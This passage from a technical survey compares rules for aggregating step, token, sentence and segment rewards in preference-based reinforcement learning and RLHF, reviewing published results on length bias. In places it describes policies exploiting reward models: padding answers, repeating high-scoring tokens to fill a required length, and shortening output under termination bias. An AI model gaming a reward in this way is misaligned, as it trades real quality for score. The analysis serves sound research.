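Discarding the weights causes a second problem. During fitting, the gradient on a step reward is proportional to the step's weight, so the comparisons barely constrain the reward of a step that gets little attention, yet that reward counts as much as any other in policy training. Kim and colleagues also shift and rescale the rewards using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, which fixes c by convention.

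*PAWS* (2026) tested the effect of a related mismatch. It fitted a transformer to 500 preferences between 64-step segments, then used it to update a policy with segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. The success rate fell with each reduction in length. The paper also compared the learned policies' rankings of segments with an expert's. The rank correlation was 0.22 after segment-level updates and 0.05 after step-level updates, so scoring whole segments helped, though neither policy's ranking matched the expert's closely.

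### Results on segments of 100 steps

Kim and colleagues tested the Preference Transformer on twelve fixed datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks involve walking or hopping forwards, and the robot-arm tasks involve lifting a cube or moving a can. Kim and colleagues labelled the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset, and trained policies with the same offline algorithm for every reward model. The table gives average results over eight runs. AntMaze and locomotion scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the robot-arm figures are success rates.

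| Tasks | True task reward | Summed reward, current step only | Summed reward with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The weights often peaked at events a person would notice, such as the ant turning towards the goal or flipping over. But the Preference Transformer differs from the summed model in its architecture, use of history and weights, so we can't tell from the table how much the weights contributed. Comparing it with the model with memory, which uses history and equal weights, doesn't isolate their effect either, because that model is an LSTM.

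In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from a program that always chose the segment with the higher sum of true rewards. The gap on locomotion almost disappeared, with the summed model scoring 79.6 and the Preference Transformer 80.1. On AntMaze it remained large, at 26.3 against 50.0. Because the program weighted every step equally, the Preference Transformer's advantage on AntMaze cannot come from matching unequal weights in the labeller's judgement. Kim and colleagues think the model's use of history produced rewards that were easier to learn from.

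Every segment had 100 steps, or about three seconds of video, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about length bias.

### How large the advantage is

Later work found a smaller advantage. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retrained the summed model on the eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets, tuning it more carefully and adding training examples cut from the labelled segments. The model's average score rose from the 67.6 reported by Kim and colleagues to 83.7, above the Preference Transformer's 79.2. The paper copied the Preference Transformer's results without retuning it, and did not test AntMaze, where the original gap was largest.

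The same paper shows how much an undetermined constant can matter. Its method learns the values of actions directly, without a separate reward network, and penalises large implied rewards. With equal-length segments, the preference loss alone would let these rewards drift upwards together, and the estimated values with them. Removing the penalty cut the score from 73.6 to 10.4 on one Hopper dataset, and the success rate from 57.6 to 13.8 per cent on a robot-arm dataset.

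*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) built new datasets from the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, because policies trained on the older locomotion and maze data can score well even with wrong rewards. With 500 comparisons, the Preference Transformer raised success on a lever-pulling task from 51 to 82 per cent but lowered it on a sweeping task from 80 to 43 per cent. Across all eight tasks, the Preference Transformer averaged 40.9 per cent and the summed model 40.4. With 1,000 comparisons, the summed model averaged 43.8 per cent and the Preference Transformer 38.7. Attention and memory seem to help on some tasks but not to be better overall.

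### Using attention to spread a sum

Attention can also guide the step rewards without changing the aggregation rule. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the plain sum as the score. They train a separate transformer to predict the next state from the steps so far, and treat the steps that it attends to most as the important ones. If α(t) is the attention on step t and R is the segment's predicted return, the target for that step is

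α(t) × R

Training minimises the usual preference loss plus a multiple of the mean squared difference between the step rewards and these targets. In the three-step example, R is 5, so attention weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 give targets of 1.5, 1 and 2.5, which add up to 5. The extra loss therefore affects how the return is divided between steps, and the preferences determine which segment should have the higher return.

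This method, called Hindsight PRIOR, avoids the mismatch in the Preference Transformer because it sums the same step rewards during fitting and policy training. But it keeps the sum's sensitivity to length and to c. Attention is never negative, so all the targets in a segment have the same sign as the segment's return. In a segment with a positive return, the extra loss pulls even harmful steps towards positive rewards. This could add to survival bias where an agent can prolong an episode.

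Verma and Metcalf tested the method with computer-generated labels while the policy was still learning. The main baseline, PEBBLE, uses the same training procedure without the attention targets. Relative to a policy trained on the true reward, Hindsight PRIOR had an average success rate of 0.66 on six Meta-World tasks, and PEBBLE had 0.56. On three locomotion tasks, their relative returns were 0.59 and 0.48. In a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20 per cent of its labels wrong beat PEBBLE with perfect labels.

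Verma and Metcalf ran two further tests to examine the source of the gain. Giving every step an equal target of R/T performed about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, so the choice of which steps get more reward seems to matter. When they made the extra loss so large that it swamped the preferences, the agent learned nothing useful, since predicting the next state well gives little information about which states people like.

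Most of the comparisons used 50-step segments. Performance was similar in a separate test with 200-step segments, which shows that the method can handle longer segments. That test did not compare short segments with long ones, so we can't tell from it how the method would rank segments of different lengths.

*AttnSR* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, limits the total that attention can distribute. Each run keeps its reward for the final outcome and gets an additional budget for its intermediate steps:

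budget = β × C × (outcome − recent average outcome)

The outcome, its average and the confidence C all lie between 0 and 1, so the budget never exceeds β in size, however long the run is. Attention determines each step's share. Suppose a run succeeds with an outcome of 1 when the recent average is 0.4, and C is 1. The intermediate steps then share 0.6β, so the average step gets 0.1β if there are six of them and 0.01β if there are sixty. A run that does worse than average has a negative budget, which at the same confidence is also the same total for short and long runs.

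This design treats attention as a measure of a step's relevance and takes the sign of each step's reward from the outcome. A good step in a failed run still gets a negative reward, but adding steps no longer increases the total.

### Weighting the sentences of a response

Language models produce text of varying length, so the choice of weights matters more there. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score responses sentence by sentence. After each sentence, their model gives a running score to everything written so far. The reward for a sentence is the change in this running score:

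r(i) = f(prompt and sentences 1 to i) − f(prompt and sentences 1 to i − 1)

An attention layer then weights the changes by comparing the text up to each sentence with the full response.

Suppose the running score is 1 for the prompt and 3, 3.5 and 3.2 after the three sentences of a response. Each sentence's reward is the change in that score, so the rewards are 2, 0.5 and −0.3. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 1.09. Without weights, the rewards add up to 2.2, which is the final running score minus the prompt's score. A plain sum therefore doesn't grow by a fixed amount with each sentence. The prompt's score cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, so the plain sum is equivalent to an ordinary model that scores the complete response once.

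Setting every weight to 1 reduces Qiu and colleagues' method to a response-level model. They conclude that any equal weights do the same, but weights of 1 divided by the number of sentences do not. With those weights, a four-sentence response that takes the running score from 1 to 5 averages 1 per sentence. A two-sentence response that takes it from 1 to 4 averages 1.5, so it gets the higher reward despite its lower final score.

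Their equation for policy training keeps the attention weights, which the Preference Transformer drops at that stage. The total reward for a response can therefore match the score used in fitting. The pseudocode shows only the unweighted sentence rewards, but omitting the weights would matter less here than in the Preference Transformer, because the total would still be a difference between two running scores.

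To test the method, they trained policies with different reward models and used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to compare the policies' responses to 805 prompts. They report the raw win rate and a length-controlled rate, which estimates the result if the responses had been equally long. Against a response-level reward model, the sentence-level method won 58.5 per cent of comparisons, but only 51.4 per cent after length control, so most of its advantage was associated with longer responses.

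The win rate against a token-level reward model rose from 53.4 to 62.8 per cent after length control. This suggests that the token-level model produced longer responses and gained from the judge's preference for length. Qiu and colleagues describe that model as summing its token rewards, and a sum of mostly positive rewards would be expected to favour longer responses. However, the two models also differ in how finely they divide the text.

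The length of the text units a reward model scores can affect how it treats repetition. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows the rewards for a response that repeats whole sentences. A token-level model still gives high rewards to some tokens in the second repeat, while the paper's model, which scores longer pieces of text, gives the repeated sentences consistently low rewards. Summing the token-level rewards would encourage a policy to repeat itself. The paper gives one example of this and doesn't report how often it occurs.

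### Whether the sentence weights help

Qiu and colleagues also tested a model without either of their additions, replacing the changes with running scores and the attention weights with a plain average. Its win rate was 40.1 per cent, below the response-level model's 44.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that the additions work, but because they removed both at once, the test cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the changes. The 3.9-point gap is also small, given that their main results imply a win rate of 41.5 per cent for the response-level model, 2.5 points below the figure used here.

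An experiment in the appendix isolates the effect of the weights and omits the special marker that normally marks the end of each sentence for the reward model. The table gives each variant's win rate against the response-level model.

| Sentence score | Aggregation | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | Plain average | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| Running score | Attention weights | 52.7% | 49.8% |
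| Change in running score | Attention weights | 54.9% | 52.2% |

The first two variants differ only in their weights. Attention lowered the raw win rate by five points and did not change the length-controlled rate. Using changes instead of running scores added about two points to both rates. In this experiment, defining each sentence's reward as a change helped more than learning the weights. The plain average had the highest raw win rate, although it had lost to the response-level model when the marker was present. Policy training used one random seed, so differences of a few points may not be reliable.

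### From short texts to long ones

Classifiers provide a clearer test of attention across different lengths than reward models do. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small networks that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design combines token scores using attention weights that sum to 1, much like the Preference Transformer. After training on short prompts, it flagged too many harmless long ones.

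Long prompts can also dilute a real signal. If one token's attention product is 5 higher than those of all the other tokens, which are equal, its weight is 60 per cent in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 1.5 per cent in one of 10,000. A bounded score can therefore still change with length, because the same total weight is shared among more tokens.

Kramár and colleagues replaced the softmax with a hard maximum, which takes the highest token score from each of several attention heads and adds these up. Another version computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which limits dilution to the tokens in one window. The hard maximum classified long prompts more accurately than the existing designs, even though it has its own length bias, because an extra token can raise a maximum but never lower it.

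They chose not to train on long prompts because this would have raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results. A reward model with attention pooling faces the same problem if its comparisons contain short responses and the policy later learns to write long ones. Unlike these probes, it has no fixed alarm threshold, but a shift in its scores with length could still change which of two responses ranks higher.

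## Four ways to combine token rewards in summarisation

Learned weights are hard to evaluate because they are usually introduced with other changes to the reward model. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison by training a token-level reward model with each of four fixed rules (sum, mean, soft maximum and soft minimum) and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The main test was news summarisation, where the texts differ in length.

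### How the token rewards are learned and used

The reward model reads an article and the summary so far, and gives each new token a reward between 0 and 1. To train it, a language model writes three summaries of the same article, and an automatic metric called Meteor ranks them by how well their words match a reference summary from the dataset. No people take part in the ranking. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two texts. If the aggregated scores are S₁, S₂ and S₃, from best to worst, the probability of the recorded ranking is

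e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂ + e^S₃) × e^S₂ / (e^S₂ + e^S₃)

The first factor is the chance of picking the best text out of three, and the second is the chance of picking the next best out of the remaining two. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49 per cent.

The language model then learns to reproduce the reference summaries, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but pays more attention to some tokens than to others. The weight of each token is its share of the summary's total reward:

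w(t) = r(t) / [r(1) + … + r(T)]

These weights always add up to 1, so the language model never maximises a total reward in this task. A reward model that favours length can therefore change which parts of the reference summaries get the most weight in training, but it can't directly push the language model to write more.

The constant c still affects the token weights. Suppose two tokens have rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, which gives them weights of 25 and 75 per cent. If both rewards were 0.6 higher, the weights would be 44 and 56 per cent, much closer to the equal weights of ordinary fine-tuning. Under the mean, both cases fit the rankings equally well, so how selective the training is depends partly on the level at which the rewards happen to settle.

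### Why the sum favours length here

Yang and colleagues point out that summing rewards makes sense for a robot that should walk as long as possible, but that a good summary need not be long. Since token rewards can't be negative, adding tokens to the end of a summary can never lower its sum.

The model can still rank a long summary below an unrelated short one, but only by giving its tokens lower rewards. If a 5-token text averages 0.9 per token, a 15-token text scores lower only if it averages less than 0.3. Ordinary, accurate words in a long summary would then have to get much lower rewards than similar words in a short one.

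The alternatives to the sum use C, the average length of the texts being ranked, to keep scores on roughly the same scale as the sum:

- Scaled mean: (C / T) × [r(1) + … + r(T)]
- Soft maximum: C × β × log[e^(r(1)/β) + … + e^(r(T)/β)]
- Soft minimum: the same formula with β replaced by −β

The temperature β controls how strongly the soft rules emphasise extreme rewards, with smaller values giving more emphasis. The experiments used β = 2.

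Yang and colleagues illustrate the first two rules with texts of 5 and 15 identical tokens, each with a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, and the scaled means are both 10. They don't apply the soft rules to this example, but the printed formulas give the results below.

| Rule | 5 tokens | 15 tokens | Lead of the longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Scaled mean | 10 | 10 | 0 |
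| Soft maximum, as printed | 42.2 | 64.2 | 22.0 |
| Soft minimum, as printed | −22.2 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| Either soft rule, dividing by T inside the logarithm | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The soft maximum, proposed as a remedy for length bias, more than doubles the longer text's lead. The soft minimum gives the shorter text an equally large lead.

### The hidden length term

The cause is that the soft maximum adds up T exponentials without dividing by T. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

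soft maximum = C × β × log T + C × β × log[average of e^(r/β)]

The first part depends only on length. Near the average length, each extra token adds about β, or 2 points, to this part, whereas a token can add at most 1 point to a sum of token rewards. The second part measures the token rewards and always lies between 0 and C.

With β = 2, length alone can decide the ranking. If one text is more than 1.65 times as long as another, the difference in the first part exceeds C, the most that the second part can offset. The printed soft maximum then ranks the longer text higher, and the printed soft minimum ranks it lower, whatever the token rewards are. Even under the sum, a long text can rank below a shorter one if its token rewards are near zero.

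At this temperature the soft maximum also gives little extra weight to the highest rewards. Rewards between 0 and 1 give exponentials between 1 and 1.65, so the best token in a text counts at most 1.65 times as much as the worst. For a text in which half the tokens have a reward of 1 and the other half 0, dividing by T inside the logarithm and leaving out the factor C gives a soft maximum of 0.56 and a soft minimum of 0.44, compared with a mean of 0.5. The corrected rules would therefore be close to the mean, while the printed ones are close to the mean plus or minus a large bonus for length.

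Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as "not confounded by individual lengths", which is true of the corrected formula but not the printed one. Their released code may divide by length even though the paper's formula does not.

### Results on news summaries

ROUGE, the metric used to compare the rules, measures the overlap between a generated summary and the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The score usually combines precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary.

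The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T5-small and T5-base are two sizes of the same language model. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Rule | CNN/DailyMail, T5-small | XSum, T5-small | CNN/DailyMail, T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.94 (0.02) | 33.62 (0.03) | 43.09 (0.06) |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 (0.06) | 33.57 (0.02) | 42.92 (0.14) |
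| Sum | 40.70 (0.06) | 33.27 (0.09) | 42.86 (0.08) |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 (0.08) | 32.50 (0.14) | 42.38 (0.17) |
| One reward for the whole summary | 40.20 (0.07) | 32.56 (0.08) | 42.10 (0.15) |

Of the four rules, the mean scored highest and the soft maximum lowest in every column. The mean's lead over the sum is probably real, since it is larger than the variation between runs, but it is only 0.24, 0.35 and 0.23 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of T5-small scored 38.88 on CNN/DailyMail and 31.79 on XSum, so the sum achieved 88 per cent of the mean's improvement over fine-tuning on the first and 81 per cent on the second.

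Replacing the sum with the mean raised the average of the three ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail by only 0.26 points, but other design choices mattered even less. Ranking three summaries at a time instead of two added 0.11 points, and retraining the reward model as the language model improved added 0.10. With T5-small, combining token rewards with the soft maximum did worse than using a single reward for the whole summary.

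Twenty evaluators also rated summaries of 100 articles on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues' method averaged 3.61, compared with 2.92 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.88 for the reference summaries. The ratings cover only one version of the method, so they don't show whether readers would notice the difference between a mean and a sum.

### Whether length explains the gain

Yang and colleagues take the mean's higher scores as confirmation that unequal lengths had interfered with learning under the sum. This is plausible, but the results tables list only quality scores. To attribute the gain to length, we would also need the average length of the summaries produced under each rule.

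ROUGE is sensitive to length. Suppose a reference has 50 words and a summary has 40, of which 18 match. Precision is 45 per cent, recall is 36 per cent, and the combined ROUGE-1 score is 40. Deleting one word that doesn't match raises the score to 40.45. That gain of 0.45 is almost twice the mean's lead over the sum on CNN/DailyMail, so a length difference of less than one word per summary could account for the lead.

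The Meteor scores are weak evidence against such a simple explanation. Meteor weights recall more than precision, which tends to favour longer summaries. If summing had mainly made the summaries longer, its Meteor score should have stayed high, but with T5-base it was 34.74, compared with 35.23 for the mean. The evidence is weak because the sum's score varied by 0.37 between runs.

The length term seems a more likely cause of the soft maximum's poor result than the explanation Yang and colleagues suggest, that a few keywords can't identify a good summary. At a temperature of 2, the soft maximum hardly singles out keywords. If the code had divided by length, the soft maximum should have scored almost the same as the mean, but with T5-small it scored about a point lower.

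The soft minimum complicates this explanation because it nearly matched the mean, even though its printed formula has a length term of the same size. Yang and colleagues also varied its temperature from 0.25 to 4. That would change the lead of the 5-token text over the 15-token text from 2.7 to 43.9, but the average ROUGE score stayed between 32.47 and 32.51.

The ranking data could explain why a bonus for length hurt and a penalty did not. When the length term already ranks a pair of summaries correctly, the loss is near zero and the model learns almost nothing from that pair. If Meteor usually preferred the longer summary, the soft maximum would have learned mainly from the minority of pairs in which the shorter one won, while the soft minimum would have learned from the majority. The lengths of the ranked summaries would show whether this happened.

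### A task with fixed length

A second task removes length from the comparison because every output is five tokens long. A small language model writes prompts that help a larger model classify texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. The prompts need not make sense. One of the best for film reviews was "MovieMovieFilm rated Grade". The reward model learns from rankings of five prompts, ordered by how much more probability the larger model gives to the correct class than to the most probable wrong one.

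Because every prompt has five tokens, the sum and the scaled mean are identical, and the log T term is the same for every prompt. The table shows classification accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Rule | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | 92.6 (1.7) | 94.7 (0.6) | 82.8 (1.5) |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 (1.8) | 94.4 (0.8) | 82.4 (1.1) |
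| Soft maximum | 91.2 (2.5) | 94.8 (0.5) | 83.3 (1.4) |

The soft maximum did slightly better than the sum on Yelp and AG News, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the importance of one or two key tokens in a prompt. The differences are well within the standard deviations, and the two rules should rank prompts almost identically when lengths are equal and the temperature is 2. The soft maximum did clearly worse only in summarisation, which is consistent with its length term being the cause. However, the two tasks also train the language model in different ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

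Here the language model does maximise reward. Training picks a random position in the prompt and raises the expected reward of the token there, which amounts to maximising the mean over positions, so both stages use the same rule. When Yang and colleagues required prompts of 10 or 20 tokens, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.6 per cent to 86.0 and 80.9 per cent respectively. The longer prompts were mostly repetition, and one contained the words "Movie" and "Video" seven times each. Averaging removes the incentive to add tokens, but it doesn't stop a policy from filling a required length with copies of a token that scores well.

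### Fitted on a mean, then used token by token

Later work on chat models still averaged the token rewards when fitting the reward model, but gave them separately to PPO, which sums them. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. They asked Claude 2, a language model, to improve the less preferred response in each pair with as few changes as possible, then trained the reward model to prefer the edited version. Most tokens are the same in both versions, so the comparison shows more precisely which words made the difference.

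The mean handles such pairs awkwardly when an edit changes the length. If the shared tokens have the same rewards in both versions, their contribution to the difference in scores is

(1/T_edited − 1/T_original) × [sum of the shared tokens' rewards]

This is zero only if the lengths are equal or the shared rewards add up to zero. Suppose the original has 100 tokens averaging 0.5, and the edit inserts 25 more without changing the rest. The shared tokens contribute 0.5 to the original's score but only 0.4 to the edited version's, so the new tokens must average more than 0.5 for the improved version to score higher. With a sum, the shared tokens would cancel at any length, and the new tokens would only need a positive total. Xu and colleagues simplify their loss by assuming equal lengths.

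In policy training, each token gets its own reward from the model, which creates the mismatch described in the first section.

Xu and colleagues had Claude compare each policy's responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Ordinary RLHF won 46.5 per cent of comparisons. Training on the edited data won 51.2 per cent with one reward per response and 51.6 per cent with token rewards, each with a margin of 1.8 points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the data. The main benefit of token rewards was to cut policy training from four hours to two. The reported results don't include response length, so we can't tell whether summing the rewards encouraged longer responses.

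### Rewards for segments of text

Yang and several co-authors returned to the problem in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, which does report lengths. It scores pieces of text that are typically a few words long. A new piece starts wherever the language model is especially uncertain about the next token, since words within a phrase are easier to predict than the first word of the next phrase.

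The paper fits the reward model on the mean of the segment rewards. It justifies this choice with examples from its dataset, where the preferred responses contain more of the key phrases that answer the question, and warns that other data may need a different rule. Policy training then maximises the sum.

The table gives results for Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 model compares the responses with those of a fixed reference model.

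| Rewards used in policy training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 |
| One score per response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 |
| Token rewards | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 |
| Sentence rewards | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 |
| Segment rewards, summed | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 |
| Segment rewards, averaged into one score | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 |
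| Response-level model applied to each segment | 14.39% | 6.46% | 691 |

The rows for summed and averaged segment rewards use the same reward model, so comparing them directly tests the effect of the mismatch. Summing made responses about 9 per cent longer than averaging did, but it also raised the length-controlled win rate by almost four points, so the mismatch seems to have done little harm here. However, the averaged version gives its score only at the end of the response, and part of the difference may come from when the policy receives feedback.

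*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* reports a similar comparison using attention-weighted sentence rewards. Giving the rewards sentence by sentence beat giving their total at the end in 55.8 per cent of comparisons, and in 53.4 per cent after controlling for length. Earlier feedback can help even when the total stays the same. The paper describes its token-level baseline, taken from Yang and colleagues, as a sum, but Yang and colleagues got their best summarisation results with the mean.

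In the last row of the table, the policy learned to write less than half as much as the starting model, which looks like termination bias in a language model. The reward model was trained to score complete responses but was used here to score every partial one. Unfinished answers probably got low scores, and if those scores were negative after normalisation, each additional segment would have lowered the total.

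The aggregation rule is not always the cause of longer output. Training with one score per response, which does not add up token rewards, raised the average length from 1,473 to 2,164 characters. Token rewards gave shorter responses than a single score on Phi-3-mini and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (1,744 against 2,218), but longer ones on Phi-3.1-mini (1,687 against 1,542). An update to Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper reports that token rewards also beat a single score on Llama 3.1, by 45.8 to 40.8 per cent after controlling for length, but does not give the lengths.

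### How normalising and spreading rewards changes length

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* normalises segment rewards according to their position, after fitting the reward model and before training the policy. Opening phrases tend to get low rewards because they contain little information about the question. The method fits the mean and standard deviation of the rewards as linear functions of log p, where p is the segment's relative position, from just above 0 at the start of a response to 1 at the end. It then subtracts the mean for that position from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

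A typical segment then gets a reward of about zero at any position, so adding ordinary text no longer raises the sum. This sets c by convention, separately for each position. However, the estimates come from a fixed set of responses. If the policy learns to write better segments than those in the set, most of its segments will have positive rewards, and adding more segments will again raise the sum.

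Responses averaged 2,257 characters with this normalisation and 2,446 without any. Subtracting a single overall mean and dividing by a single standard deviation gave 2,420, only slightly shorter than with no normalisation, so c does not seem to have been the main reason the unnormalised responses were long. The length-controlled win rate was 31.05 per cent with the positional method, 19.64 without normalisation and 17.34 with the overall mean and standard deviation.

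The paper also tests three ways of distributing a segment's reward over its tokens. For a ten-token segment with a reward of −2, they give:

- **No spreading:** −2 on one token and 0 on the other nine, for a total of −2
- **Even split:** −0.2 on each token, also for a total of −2
- **Repetition:** −2 on each token, for a total of −20

Responses averaged 2,666 characters with no spreading, 2,257 with an even split and 1,795 with repetition. Repetition changes the aggregation rule by giving long segments more weight. The paper found that overlong texts often contained some very negative segments, and repetition makes these lower the total far more. A response's total is the same with no spreading as with an even split, yet the average lengths differ by about 400 characters. The paper suggests that, without spreading, the zeros on the remaining tokens dilute the negative signal. If so, the timing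 of rewards can bias length even when the aggregation rule is the same.

Which of these two methods looks better depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, both had a raw win rate of 34.53 per cent, but the even split led by 31.05 to 25.98 per cent after length control. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the method with longer responses led by 39.1 to 34.0 per cent. The paper reports only raw win rates for Arena-Hard.

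## Long answers from language models trained on a single learned score

Language models usually aren't trained with rewards for individual tokens or segments. The usual RLHF reward model, like the one in *OR Else*, gives a complete response one number, which a final layer computes from the network's internal state at the last token. Because there are no per-step rewards to sum, any length bias must come from the comparisons used to train the reward model or from how the network fitted them.

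The comparisons still do not determine the zero point of the scores. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point can differ between prompts. This does not affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt, but it can distort measurements of length bias that pool responses to different prompts.

The usual objective in policy training contains only one sum, a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty adds up token log-ratios like those in *LaSeR*, so it tends to be larger for longer answers.

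### Early measurements

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They fitted reward models to three sets of comparisons and used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each. The first set, WebGPT, contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions. The second, Stack, contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. The third, RLCD, contains dialogue in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

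| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

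For the last row, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. However, the second figure is based on limited data, because few WebGPT responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a run with a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths stayed closer together, and length did not explain 15.1 per cent of the reward gain. The method also attributes to length any gain from content that makes a response longer, such as a useful example.

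The scores correlate strongly with length, even though the data favoured long answers only slightly. A WebGPT model whose only information was which response was longer would do best to score that response 0.23 higher, which corresponds to a 55.7 per cent chance of being preferred. The correlation can still be high because it measures how much of the variation in scores follows length, not how large the effect is. Even a small length effect can decide most rankings if the model has learned little else, and the WebGPT model, with an accuracy of 61.5 per cent, had not learned much.

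To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the preferred response in each training pair, averaged over several passes through the data. Most of these differences were near zero. When the model strongly favored the preferred response, that response was usually longer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. A few easy pairs in which the preferred response was longer seem to have had the most influence on what the model learned. But retraining on roughly the half of the data with low-confidence predictions only reduced the correlation between length and score on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.67, and it lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

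Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in a reward model fitted to Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Across 4,000 responses, the scores rose clearly with length. The responses came from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF, so the bias was present before any policy was trained to maximize the score.

### A reward that only counts tokens

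Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer gets 0.64, a 156-token answer gets 1 and a 230-token answer gets 0.53. The table shows how often simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's, with average token counts in brackets.

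| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward never beat the formula by more than two points. Any preference the annotators have for long answers can't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers won only about half the time, even though it was longer than the answer from the policy trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may have discouraged repetitive filler, so that the policy learned to write more descriptive answers as well as longer ones.

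### Reward models in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They measured the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad responses. They also checked how often each model scored a correct solution to a school maths problem above an incorrect one. Some correct solutions were concise, averaging 171 words, and others were verbose, averaging 477, while the incorrect solutions averaged 184.

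| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Correlation with length | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 26.4% | 0.611 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 0.465 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 0.369 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 0.296 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 0.267 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

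More accurate models have lower correlations, but all five correlations are positive. On the maths test, however, DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and it strongly favoured verbose ones. The four newer models did the opposite, often scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was curated to remove the preference for verbosity and seems to have overcorrected.

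The two tests can disagree because the benchmark correlation pools different prompts. If a model gives higher scores to all answers to essay questions, which are long, score and length will correlate even if length never affects the choice between two essays. The comparisons do not determine this offset between prompts. Only the correlation within a prompt affects which answer a model would choose. On one set of sampled responses to AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues found that the correlation averaged 0.316 in magnitude when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within a prompt.

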